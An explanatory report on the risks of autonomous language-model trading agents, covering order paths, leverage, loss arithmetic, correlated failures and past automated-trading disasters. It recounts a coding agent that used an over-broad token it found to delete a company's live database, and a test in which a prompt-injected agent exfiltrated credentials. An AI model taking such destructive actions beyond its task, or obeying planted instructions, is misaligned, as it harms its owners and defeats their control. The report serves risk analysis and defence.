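# Operating risk in autonomous trading agents that use real money: isolation, loss limits and stricter controls

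## What is a live trading agent, and how does its decision become a trade?

An autonomous trading agent is software that decides on trades and places them without a person choosing each one. In 2026 the software is usually a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to tools that read prices and send orders to a broker or a blockchain. The agent is live when its orders move real money. Trading simulated money at current or recorded prices is called paper trading.

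Researchers tend to define a trading agent by its parts. *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), lists four: perception (taking in prices, news and charts), memory, reasoning and execution. These form a closed loop, in which the agent's orders change its account, the market's response comes back as new data, and the next decision starts from there. Older quantitative models mostly stopped at a forecast. Only 80 of the survey's 185 studies concern systems that output tradable actions and were empirically evaluated in a closed loop. A backtest (a replay of past prices) or a simulation was enough to qualify, so a paper about a "trading agent" may describe software that has never handled real money.

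### Algorithms, robo-advisers and chatbots

A fixed-rule trading algorithm follows conditions that somebody wrote in advance, such as "buy $100 of this share whenever it drops 2% in a day". The same prices produce the same orders, so anyone who can read the rule can work out beforehand what it will do. A language-model agent can take the same sentence as its instruction, but the model has to interpret it each time. It might measure the 2% from yesterday's close or from this morning's high, and it might take "whenever" to mean once a day or at every check. Because two runs on identical data may produce different orders, nobody can list the agent's possible orders in advance.

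A robo-adviser also trades without asking the customer to approve each trade, but it chooses from a much narrower set of options. The customer answers questions about goals and tolerance for loss, and the provider picks a portfolio and rebalances it for a fee. Robinhood, the US broker whose products appear most often below, runs such a service through a subsidiary registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an investment adviser. The Information reported that the service had attracted more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion by late April 2026.

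A chatbot that only advises produces text, and a person places the trade. A single setting can turn such a product into a trading agent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the pre-release terms for employees testing the broker's own agent, describes a switch named Trade Approvals. When the switch is on, the agent presents each trade and waits for the owner to confirm, and when it is off, the agent submits trades by itself. The model, tools and account are the same in both cases, but this report counts the product as a trading agent only when the switch is off. An order typed in plain English doesn't always involve an autonomous decision. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives the example "Buy $200 of Ford stock", taken from a demonstration. A customer who writes this has already chosen the trade.

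### One $1,000 order from start to finish

Robinhood's agents reach the market through a broker tool server, an interface that gives the agent a fixed set of actions. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes as an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside apps, so that they can take actions in those apps as well as answer questions. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the actions available for shares, so we can follow an order through them. The prices and sums in the example below are invented.

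Suppose an owner has put $2,500 into the agent's account and written, "If this share falls 2% or more in a day, buy $1,000 of it." The operating layer, the software around the model, must store this instruction and start the model at the right moments. Robinhood's employee terms allowed for automations that run as often as every minute.

On each run, the agent first collects data. One tool, `get_equity_quotes`, returns a stock's current price and previous close, for example $50.00 and $51.20, a fall of 2.3%. Another, `get_portfolio`, returns the account's buying power, for example $2,500. A third reports whether the stock can be traded and whether fractional shares are allowed. The operating layer puts these results in the model's prompt with the owner's instruction. The model has no other information about the account, so if a quote is ten minutes old or an earlier order is missing from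 the prompt, its decision will be based on outdated or incomplete information.

The condition holds, so the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its fields. This one requests 20 shares of the stock at no more than $50.00 each. If the model enters 1,000 in the shares field instead of the dollars field, it requests up to $50,000 of stock instead of $1,000.

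The agent must also choose the type of order. A market order buys immediately at whatever price sellers are asking. If the price has risen to $50.30 by the time the order arrives, the 20 shares cost $1,006, and the price can move much further in a thinly traded share. A limit order sets the worst acceptable price. The owner pays no more than $1,000 with a limit of $50.00, but the purchase may never happen.

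The order can then go through three checks. First, the agent can call `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns warnings to the agent. This tool is separate from `place_equity_order`, so the warnings help only if the agent calls it and acts on them. If approvals are on, the owner sees the order next. The broker applies its own tests last, including whether the account can pay. The mistaken order for 1,000 shares fails there because $2,500 cannot buy $50,000 of stock without a very large loan. An order for the wrong company passes. An accidental repeat of the $1,000 order also passes, because the account can afford both.

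Robinhood then sends the order to a trading firm or an exchange. Suppose 12 of the 20 shares trade at $50.00 before the price rises, and the order for the other eight stays open. The agent can still cancel the order for those eight with `cancel_equity_order`, but it cannot undo the trade of the first 12. Under the employee terms, pausing the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel any order that Robinhood has already received.

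The account now holds 12 shares and $1,900 in cash, with $400 of that set aside for the open order. On its next run, the agent has to query the account to learn this. If it looks up its positions but not its open orders, it finds $600 of stock where the owner wanted $1,000, and it may order eight more shares to make up the difference. When both orders go through, the owner has 28 shares and has spent $1,400, even though every tool returned a correct answer.

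In the United States, settlement, the exchange of shares for money, takes place one business day after the trade, but the trade binds both sides from the moment it executes. An owner who dislikes the trade can only sell the shares at the new price.

### Borrowed money, short sales and options

The notional of a position is its full market value, regardless of how much of the owner's money is behind it. Leverage is the notional divided by the owner's money. If an agent buys 20 shares with $1,000 of the owner's cash, both amounts are $1,000, so the leverage is 1 and the owner can lose at most $1,000.

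Margin is the money a trader puts up to support a position, often one larger than that money could buy. In a share account the broker lends the rest. With $1,000 of their own and $1,000 borrowed, the owner holds 40 shares with a notional of $2,000 and leverage of 2, and a 10% fall costs $200, a fifth of their money. Suppose the broker insists that the owner's money make up at least a quarter of the position. If the position is worth V, the owner's part is V − 1,000, and the limit is reached when

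(V − 1,000) / V = 0.25, or V ≈ $1,333.

That is a share price of about $33, a third below the purchase price. Below that, the broker may sell the shares without asking, which is called liquidation. If the price drops overnight from $50 to below $25, the sale no longer repays the loan, and the owner owes the broker the difference. Robinhood's employee terms allow for agent accounts with margin and warn that losses can exceed the initial investment.

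A short sale is a bet that a share's price will fall. The trader borrows 20 shares, sells them for $1,000, and must later buy 20 back to return them. If the price halves, the trader keeps $500. If it triples, buying the shares back costs $3,000 and the trader loses $2,000. The potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit.

An option gives its buyer the right to buy a share (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price until a set date. The buyer pays for this right and can lose only that payment. Each standard US contract covers 100 shares, so if a call on the $50 share costs $1 per share, $1,000 buys ten contracts with a notional of $50,000, the value of the shares they cover. Someone who sells calls without owning the shares has an uncovered short position and must deliver the shares at the fixed price if the buyer exercises the option, however high the market price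 goes.

### Brokerage accounts and crypto wallets

An agent can also trade through a crypto wallet, which skips most of the intermediate steps in the order path. A wallet is software that holds a private key, a secret number that controls the assets at one address on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no company in charge. To buy $1,000 of a token, the agent builds a transaction, usually addressed to an exchange that runs as code on the blockchain, and signs it with the key. The network checks that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough funds, but not whether the price is sensible. Execution and settlement happen together, and once the network has confirmed the transaction, nobody can recall it.

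The more serious difference is that the key also permits plain transfers. If the agent buys 20 shares by mistake, the owner can sell them, probably at some loss, but if it transfers $1,000 in crypto by mistake, the owner loses all of it unless the recipient sends it back. A broker also knows its customers, keeps the records, and can freeze an account or query a withdrawal.

Crypto at a broker falls between the two, since the company holds the keys and can refuse a request. Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that Robinhood's agents may buy and sell crypto but may not transfer it, lend it, or stake it (lock it up for a reward). Crypto is still less protected than shares. Robinhood's current product page, *Put institutional power to work*, warns that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which restores customers' missing assets when a US broker fails, does not cover crypto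 there.

### The 2026 launches and how many people use them

According to Finder, retail products arrived within about four months of one another. Public, an investing app, began rolling out its Agents on March 31, and customers must approve each agent before it goes live. Robinhood followed on May 27. The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced Coinbase for Agents on June 11, with user-set limits on trade size and spending, and SoFi launched Composer in late June. Composer follows rules that the customer sets and can backtest, so by the distinction above it is closer to a fixed-rule algorithm than to a trading agent. Webull had joined them by November, and outside agents can use it to trade futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) and event contracts, which pay out if a stated event occurs.

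Robinhood has changed what its agents may trade several times, so older descriptions are out of date. At launch, Robinhood (2026) offered a test version for shares only, in a dedicated account. It added options soon afterwards and crypto later in the year. By mid-November, according to Finder, agents could trade options and crypto and take long positions in shares (owned outright, with no short sales). They still could not place orders that combine several options, or trade futures or event contracts, and crypto trading was unavailable in some states, including New York.

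Robinhood made a larger change on September 29, when it began offering agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. Previously, they had to connect an outside agent such as Claude Code, which takes some technical skill. Roberts describes "Loops" that check the market each morning or run a strategy overnight, but Robinhood still listed that feature as coming soon at the end of October. Approvals are on by default for in-app agents. For outside agents, some customers still did not have the option to require approval in November.

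Robinhood's own counts show fast growth from a small base. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, when the broker had 27.7 million customers. The figure passed 150,000 in late September, and Finder puts the latest at about 200,000 customers, with more than $1.6 billion in notional trading volume. Those customers are about 0.7% of the 28.7 million funded customers reported in Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October earnings call that these accounts held more than $250 million in assets, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is a modest sum per customer, roughly $1,250, which is close to the invented purchase above.

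The widely repeated figure of nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on Robinhood almost certainly counts tool calls rather than trades. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform that often, but finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) gives the same figure as the number of times agents used Robinhood's tools. If agents had made 30 million trades a day for even one month, the average trade would have been only about $2, given a total of $1.6 billion. As tool calls, the figure works out to about 200 a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, most of them presumably requests for prices and balances.

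An open account also doesn't prove that an agent is trading on its own. A Robinhood vice president told The Information in July that some customers appeared to use their accounts mainly for research, while others had several agents compete to see which did best.

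## Why can a trading agent do more damage than other agents, and how is the loss calculated?

An agent's risk depends on how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure can do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible harm has grown because companies give their agents more access. Engineers call that possible harm the blast radius, meaning the most that people can lose if one agent or design fails, and how many people lose it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often trading agents fail, but an owner can work out the size of a loss beforehand with fairly simple arithmetic.

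### Trading agents beside coding and office agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) rates agents in seven fields on six properties that make a failure more damaging, including irreversibility, speed and how hard the harm is to detect. Trading is the only field rated high on all six. Crypto is rated high on every property except how hard the harm is to detect, because a public ledger makes it somewhat easier to see. Software engineering is rated medium for irreversibility and speed. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments from published work, and some look too harsh or too lenient on closer inspection.

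A trading agent's mistakes are sometimes easier to reverse than those of other agents. Programmers can usually undo a coding agent's bad edit by restoring an earlier version, and an overwritten spreadsheet does similar harm, but an office agent that sends a confidential file to a stranger does permanent harm. In a test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent copied the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. A mistaken share purchase is often easier to reverse than such a leak, because the owner of a widely traded share can sell it within seconds and lose only the gap between the buying and selling prices, plus or minus any price change in between. The "high" rating for irreversibility fits a crypto transfer, or a large order in a thinly traded share, better than a $1,000 purchase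 of a big company's stock.

Speed matters because a person needs time to notice a problem and step in. Language-model agents are slow by market standards. Wang and Saxena report that TradingAgents, a popular academic design in which several models debate each trade, takes more than 240 seconds to reach a decision, while prices change within milliseconds. Most of the danger therefore comes from market moves between decisions or while the owner is asleep. Requiring a person to approve each step slows an agent down but does not guarantee much scrutiny. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

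A trading agent can also lose money that its owner never gave it. A coding agent mostly destroys things that already exist, although one with access to a cloud account could also run up charges. A trading agent that borrows or sells options can create a large debt in an afternoon. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a separate study of options-trading agents, describes a fund run by humans that sold uncovered options on natural gas. In 2018 the gas price jumped 18%, and the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and they might owe their broker more.

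A trading agent's mistake can directly benefit whoever is on the other side of the trade. If an agent offers $52 for a share worth $50, the seller gains the extra $2 and has a reason to watch for the next such offer. A counterparty only needs to leave an offer in the market to profit this way, whereas a thief who wants to profit from a coding agent's mistake has to break in or steal something. The options study describes how a trader could exploit an agent on purpose. In a thinly traded option, the agent's order may be the only one on display, so a patient observer can learn what makes the agent buy. The observer then publishes something that triggers a purchase and sells to the agent at a poor price. Each trade is small and looks ordinary, so the trick can work many times. Wang and Saxena derived this attack from how options markets work, and they found no public report of an autonomous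 options agent losing money.

The last difference is noise. Software that stops working usually gets noticed, but a trading account loses money on many days when nothing is wrong. Suppose a fault costs an account 0.2% a day on average, and ordinary price changes move the account up or down by about 1% a day. After d days the fault has cost about 0.2d percent, while the typical effect of luck is √d percent. At 25 days both are 5%, so an owner looking at the balance cannot tell a broken agent from an unlucky one. The fault reaches twice the size of the noise only when

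0.2d = 2√d, or d = 100 trading days.

By then, nearly a fifth of the account is gone. An owner who compares each order with the instructions would find the fault much sooner than one who watches profits. Coding agents have a similar problem. Wang and Saxena rate software engineering high for hidden harm because a subtle security hole looks like ordinary code.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms, tests how far this contrast holds. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to April 24, 2026. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that founder Jeremy Crane said the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credentials problem during a routine task in the company's test environment. It tried to fix the problem by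 deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of stored password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, far more than the task needed. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

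Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and restored the deleted data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Most early coverage treated the data as lost, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's first replies suggested the same. Although the data was recovered, the 30 hours of disruption to PocketOS and its customers could not be undone.

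PocketOS could not have counted on that rescue. Less than two weeks earlier, another customer had asked for help with a deleted volume in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those deletions as well.

The case weakens any claim that trading agents are uniquely dangerous, because it shows that a coding agent with access to a business's systems can do more damage than a trading agent with a small cash account. The incident took nine seconds, which is less time than most trading agents need to make a single decision and much faster than the medium rating for software would suggest. PocketOS nearly lost three months of reservations for all its clients, while the average agent account at Robinhood holds about $1,250.

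The remaining differences are narrower. Railway could restore the database because a second copy existed, but a backup can't recover money that now belongs to someone else. Nobody profited from the deletion, and the company noticed it almost immediately. In a single account, a trading agent can combine fast execution, irreversible trades, borrowed money, counterparties who exploit its mistakes, and faults that go unnoticed. How much it can lose depends on the money and permissions its owner has given it.

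### A rough loss model

A trading agent loses money in two main ways. It pays a cost every time it trades, and it holds positions whose prices can move against it. A rough formula adds the two:

L = r·n·T·c + G·g

In this calculation, r is the number of orders per minute, n is the notional of each order, T is the number of minutes until someone or something stops the agent, and c is the cost per dollar traded. G is the open exposure, or the notional of the positions the agent still holds, and g is the fraction by which prices move against them.

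Suppose a faulty agent places 10 orders a minute, each for $1,000, and runs for 30 minutes. It trades $300,000 in total. If each dollar traded costs half a cent, the first part of the formula gives

10 × $1,000 × 30 × 0.005 = $1,500.

The agent can do this with far less than $300,000. In a crypto account, where each trade settles at once, it can buy $1,000 of a token, sell it, and buy it again. An account that started with $2,500 ends the half hour with $1,000. Limits on order size and exposure would not have prevented the loss, because no order was larger than $1,000 and the agent never held more than $1,000 of the token.

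Because the first part is a product, cutting any one factor to a tenth cuts the whole loss to a tenth. In this example, each extra minute of delay costs $50, so a fault that runs from midnight to 8 a.m. would cost $24,000 if the account had that much to lose. Conventional trading software can lose far more, as it did in 2012 when Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

A language-model agent normally trades far less often than ten times a minute, so that rate would indicate a malfunction. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a fleet of 3,505 agents that traded customers' real cryptocurrency for 21 days and ran their models 7.5 million times. Each agent averaged about 102 runs per day, or one every 14 minutes. Even if every run had led to a $1,000 order, half an hour of trading at our assumed cost would have lost only about $11. Trading costs can become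 dangerous quickly if a loop goes wrong, or gradually if an agent trades too much for months. The study found no sign that its agents could predict which way prices would move, so an owner has little reason to expect good decisions to earn those costs back.

The hardest factor to estimate is c. It includes fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and slippage, which is the difference between the price an agent expected and the one it got. For a heavily traded share, c might be a few hundredths of a percent, and the $1,500 loss would shrink to $100 or so. For an option that few people trade, c can be far larger. If buyers offer $0.90 and sellers ask $1.10, an agent that buys and immediately sells loses $0.20 on $1.10, or 18%. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 closed-loop studies of trading agents reported explicit transaction costs, so published tests often don't help in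 estimating c. c also rises with the size of the order, because a large order uses up the best prices and has to accept worse ones.

The second part of the formula works differently. Suppose an account holds $20,000 and the agent uses it at 5 times leverage, so G is $100,000. If prices move 25% the wrong way, the loss is

$100,000 × 0.25 = $25,000,

which is $5,000 more than the account holds. Stopping the agent does nothing about this by itself. If someone blocks all new orders after one minute, the $100,000 position is still there, and it keeps gaining or losing with the market until somebody closes it.

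That example also assumes the price jumps past the liquidation point, for instance over a weekend. Otherwise the broker or exchange would close the position earlier, perhaps after a 15% fall, with $5,000 left. Five times leverage is also more than a US broker may offer on an ordinary share purchase. Wang and Saxena note in their options study that a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, limits initial leverage on stock to two times. At that level, the same 25% fall would cost $10,000, and the price would have to drop by more than half before the owner owed anything.

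The formula is only a guide to the loss in one scenario at a time. The owner has to choose g, and an optimistic choice will make the estimated loss too low. The formula also leaves out theft and mistaken transfers. If an agent's key can send crypto anywhere, the possible loss is everything the key controls, regardless of the estimated trading costs.

### When is the account balance a true ceiling?

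An agent with $2,500 can lose at most $2,500 if it only buys shares, and only with cash. Without borrowing, G cannot exceed the money in the account, and g cannot exceed 100% because a price cannot fall below zero. Trading costs can reduce the balance, but the agent must stop buying when the money runs out. The agent can lose more than $2,500 if it borrows, because G can then exceed the money in the account, or if it sells short, because a price can rise by 200% or 500%, which takes g above 100%.

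Two option positions with similar names can carry very different risks. The table shows the largest possible loss for some common positions, excluding fees. The strike is the fixed price at which the option's buyer may buy or sell the share.

| Position | Largest loss | Can it exceed the money in the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought with cash | The purchase price | No |
| Shares bought partly with a loan | The full value of the shares | Yes |
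| Shares sold short | No limit | Yes |
| An option the agent bought | The payment for the option | No |
| A put sold with cash set aside to buy the shares | The strike minus the payment received | No |
| A put sold without that cash | The strike minus the payment received | Yes |
| A call sold without owning the shares | No limit | Yes |

The two puts in the table have the same maximum loss, but the owner has already set aside the money for only one of them. The loss can be large even where the last column is "No", because a put sold with cash set aside can turn almost all of that cash into shares of a collapsing company.

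Two more conditions have to hold. The agent must have no way to bring in more money, such as an automatic transfer from the owner's bank or a key that also opens another wallet. The owner must also count the current balance, not the original deposit. If the $2,500 has grown to $4,000, the agent can now lose $4,000. The owner usually pays separately for running the model, so even in a cash account the total cost can slightly exceed the ceiling.

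### An option spread with a missing leg

Traders often limit the risk of selling an option by buying another one as protection. This combination is called a spread, and each option in it is a leg. In an example from Wang and Saxena's options study, one missing leg changes the largest loss by a factor of about 25.

The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys a put with a strike of $95 that expires on the same day. After paying for the second put, it keeps $1 per share, or $100 on a standard contract of 100 shares. If the share finishes above $100, both options expire worthless and the agent keeps the $100. If the share finishes at $90, the agent must pay $100 for a share worth $90, but its own put lets it sell that share for $95. It loses $5 per share and keeps the $1 it received, so the largest loss is

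($5 − $1) × 100 = $400.

Without the protective put, the loss keeps growing as the share falls. If the share becomes worthless, the agent loses

($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900.

| Share price at expiry | Spread with both legs | Protective put missing |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $90 | $400 loss | $900 loss |
| $50 | $400 loss | $4,900 loss |
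| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The factor of 25 applies only if the company's shares lose all their value. If they fall to $90, the loss without the protective put is slightly more than double the loss with it. For simplicity, the example keeps the payment at $1 in both cases. An agent that never bought the protective put would have saved its cost, and if that was another $1 per share, the worst loss would be $9,800. With calls instead of puts, the difference between the protected and unprotected losses has no upper limit.

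The protective leg can go missing without a major error. The sale may go through while the purchase of the protective option fails, or the agent may close the protective option before the one it sold. It may also decide that the protection is a waste of money. That reasoning is persuasive because most protective options expire worthless, so dropping them improves the results in every month except the one with a very large loss.

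A limit on order size doesn't catch this, because both versions involve selling one contract on the same share, with the same bet that its price will hold up. A rule that allows one contract allows either version. Of the 13 systems in the options study that could reach an unlimited loss, four already limited order size. G·g is therefore a poor guide for options. The owner or broker has to calculate the largest loss from all the legs together, and also from each leg alone in case the others fail to trade.

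### A thousand agents with the same fault

The calculation so far covers one agent. A broker, insurer or regulator has to consider many agents, so it matters whether they fail separately or at the same time.

Imagine 1,000 agents with $5,000 each, $5 million in all. Each has a 1% chance of losing everything in a given month. The expected loss is

1,000 × $5,000 × 0.01 = $50,000 a month,

and this is the same whether the failures are independent or all have one cause.

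If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail in a typical month. In roughly 96% of months, between 4 and 16 fail, so the total loss is between $20,000 and $80,000. More than 20 fail in fewer than one month in 500. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same month is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that all 1,000 share one fault, such as a bad software update, that has a 1% chance of striking in any month. Nobody loses anything unless it strikes, and then the whole $5 million is lost. The chance of this happening is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year and about 45% over five years.

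An individual owner faces the same 1% chance either way and may not care about the difference, but anyone who has promised to cover the losses should care a great deal. A reserve of $100,000 would pay for 20 failures, which is enough for nearly every month if failures are independent, but it would cover only 2% of the losses from a common failure. A long record without losses is also weaker evidence of safety if the agents could share a fault. With independent failures, three months in a row without losses would be almost impossible, so they would be good evidence that the 1% estimate is too high. With a common fault, three such months are likely even if the estimate is right.

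Real agents probably fall between the two cases. Suppose half of each agent's 1% risk comes from a common cause and half from causes of its own. The chance of losing all $5 million is still 0.5% a month, and almost all of that chance comes from the common cause.

Trading agents probably share some failures. In 15 of the 26 systems in the options study, including all eight brokers' interfaces, one design's failure could reach every user of the platform. Wang and Saxena found that, of the 15 academic stock-trading designs in their other study, 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family and 14 read news. They also cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agents at a broker that offers a choice of model suppliers are therefore less independent of one another than the broker might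 hope.

Common failures can also increase each agent's loss, because agents that sell the same share together push its price down. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market, using trading decisions measured from real language models. A shock the size of the 2010 Flash Crash lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents that tended to sell as prices fell. This nearly doubled g in the loss model and raised the loss on a $5,000 position at the lowest price from $460 to $865.

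Timing made a large difference in the same simulation. When a false headline reached 400 agents that all made decisions at the same interval, the market crashed in every run. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs, because the sales were more spread out. With 600 agents, it crashed in 97% of runs even when the agents had separate cycles. A simulated market with a few hundred agents cannot give a threshold for a real exchange, and live agents may herd more or less strongly. But the results suggest that small differences between agents offer limited protection once enough of them react to the same thing.

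Separate accounts stop one agent from losing another owner's $5,000, but 1,000 of them can still empty in the same hour if the same faulty update reaches every agent. Preventing that requires agents that run different software, or a gradual release in which 10 agents get a new version before the other 990. If the fault appears while only those 10 have the update, the loss is at most $50,000 instead of $5 million.

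## What has happened when automated trading systems failed with real money?

The best-documented failures happened at large brokers and banks, because regulators investigated them and published detailed timelines. The two largest cases below involved conventional software rather than language models, but they are relevant to trading agents because an agent's order passes through similar stages before reaching the market, and the same gaps in controls can let a faulty order through. The known losses by language-model agents are far smaller, and most of the evidence about them comes from the agents' owners or crypto news sites.

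### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges without a person approving each one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS came to trade out of control. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

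The fault had been in Knight's code for years. Until 2003, Knight used a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight then stopped using the function but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. This left Power Peg with no check to stop it from sending orders, but Knight did not retest the function.

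In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. Its new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if every server received the new code. Knight installed it in stages starting July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

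When the retail orders arrived on August 1, seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC's press summary (2013) gives "more than 4 million" as the number of orders sent, but the full findings use that figure for completed trades and put the orders only in the "millions".

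Knight had a chance to prevent this. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30 that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders then started the old Power Peg code on those servers too, so all eight now had the fault.

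By the time the orders stopped, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and was short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about 7% of their combined $6.65 billion. That is about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction, but the average is a little misleading because Knight kept losing money after it stopped the router. In terms of the earlier loss model, most of the damage came from open exposure. Knight's own trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading volume. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty.

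Several controls could have limited the loss. A check comparing the router's outgoing orders with its incoming ones would have caught the fault almost immediately, but Knight had no such check. The account where the positions accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at that limit could have acted within seconds. Instead, Knight relied on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC found that because of these gaps, Knight had violated its market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

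Some of these controls already existed elsewhere in the firm. One trading group's strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added a checklist item, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

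### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

At Citigroup's London broker, a person made the mistake and an algorithm sent the resulting orders to the market. Traders there used an order management system to put together baskets of shares. They could then pass a basket to an execution algorithm, which split the orders into small pieces and sold them over the day. Two UK regulators investigated, and *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), traces the mistaken order through each system.

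The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion. The hypothetical $1,000 order described earlier included the same mistake.

The trader did check the size. The field they looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

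A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation box that showed a remaining value of about $196 billion. The basket was split into many separate orders, and the table accounts for the whole basket.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
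| Hard blocks cancelled part of it at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended part of it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Part could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm had already sold part of it | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm traded for just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by more than 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and could have lost much more if the algorithm had not been designed to sell gradually. An instruction to sell everything at once could have put most of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm on the market in the same 14 minutes.

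The staff responsible for catching such errors did not stop this one. The usual monitoring team was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on that desk were checking the news to see why European markets were falling. The trader found the mistake by chance, while checking that a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly, and cancelled. A second team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation.

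### Warnings and blocks

Citigroup's system used soft blocks, which display a warning that the trader can dismiss, and hard blocks, which cancel the order and which the trader cannot override. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 messages came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but the soft blocks stopped none of it because the trader could dismiss all their warnings with one click.

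One of the soft blocks, with a threshold of $100 million for the total value of a basket, was meant for this situation. But it needed the same missing market data, so it warned only that the system could not find the total, and this warning was at the bottom of the list.

Hard blocks work only if they measure the right thing at a sensible level. Citigroup's blocks in London applied to each share separately and allowed up to $2 billion per order. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million, more than 11 times the value of the whole intended basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total basket since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident.

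The New York limit was $4 billion, about 69 times what the London trader wanted to sell. It would block an order for several thousand times the intended amount, but would let through one for 50 times that amount. After the incident, Citigroup adopted the $4 billion limit in London and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

A language-model agent can be in the trader's position. For its owner, Robinhood's order-review tool is a soft block, because the agent can ignore the tool's warnings. The broker also imposes a hard block by refusing any order that the account cannot pay for.

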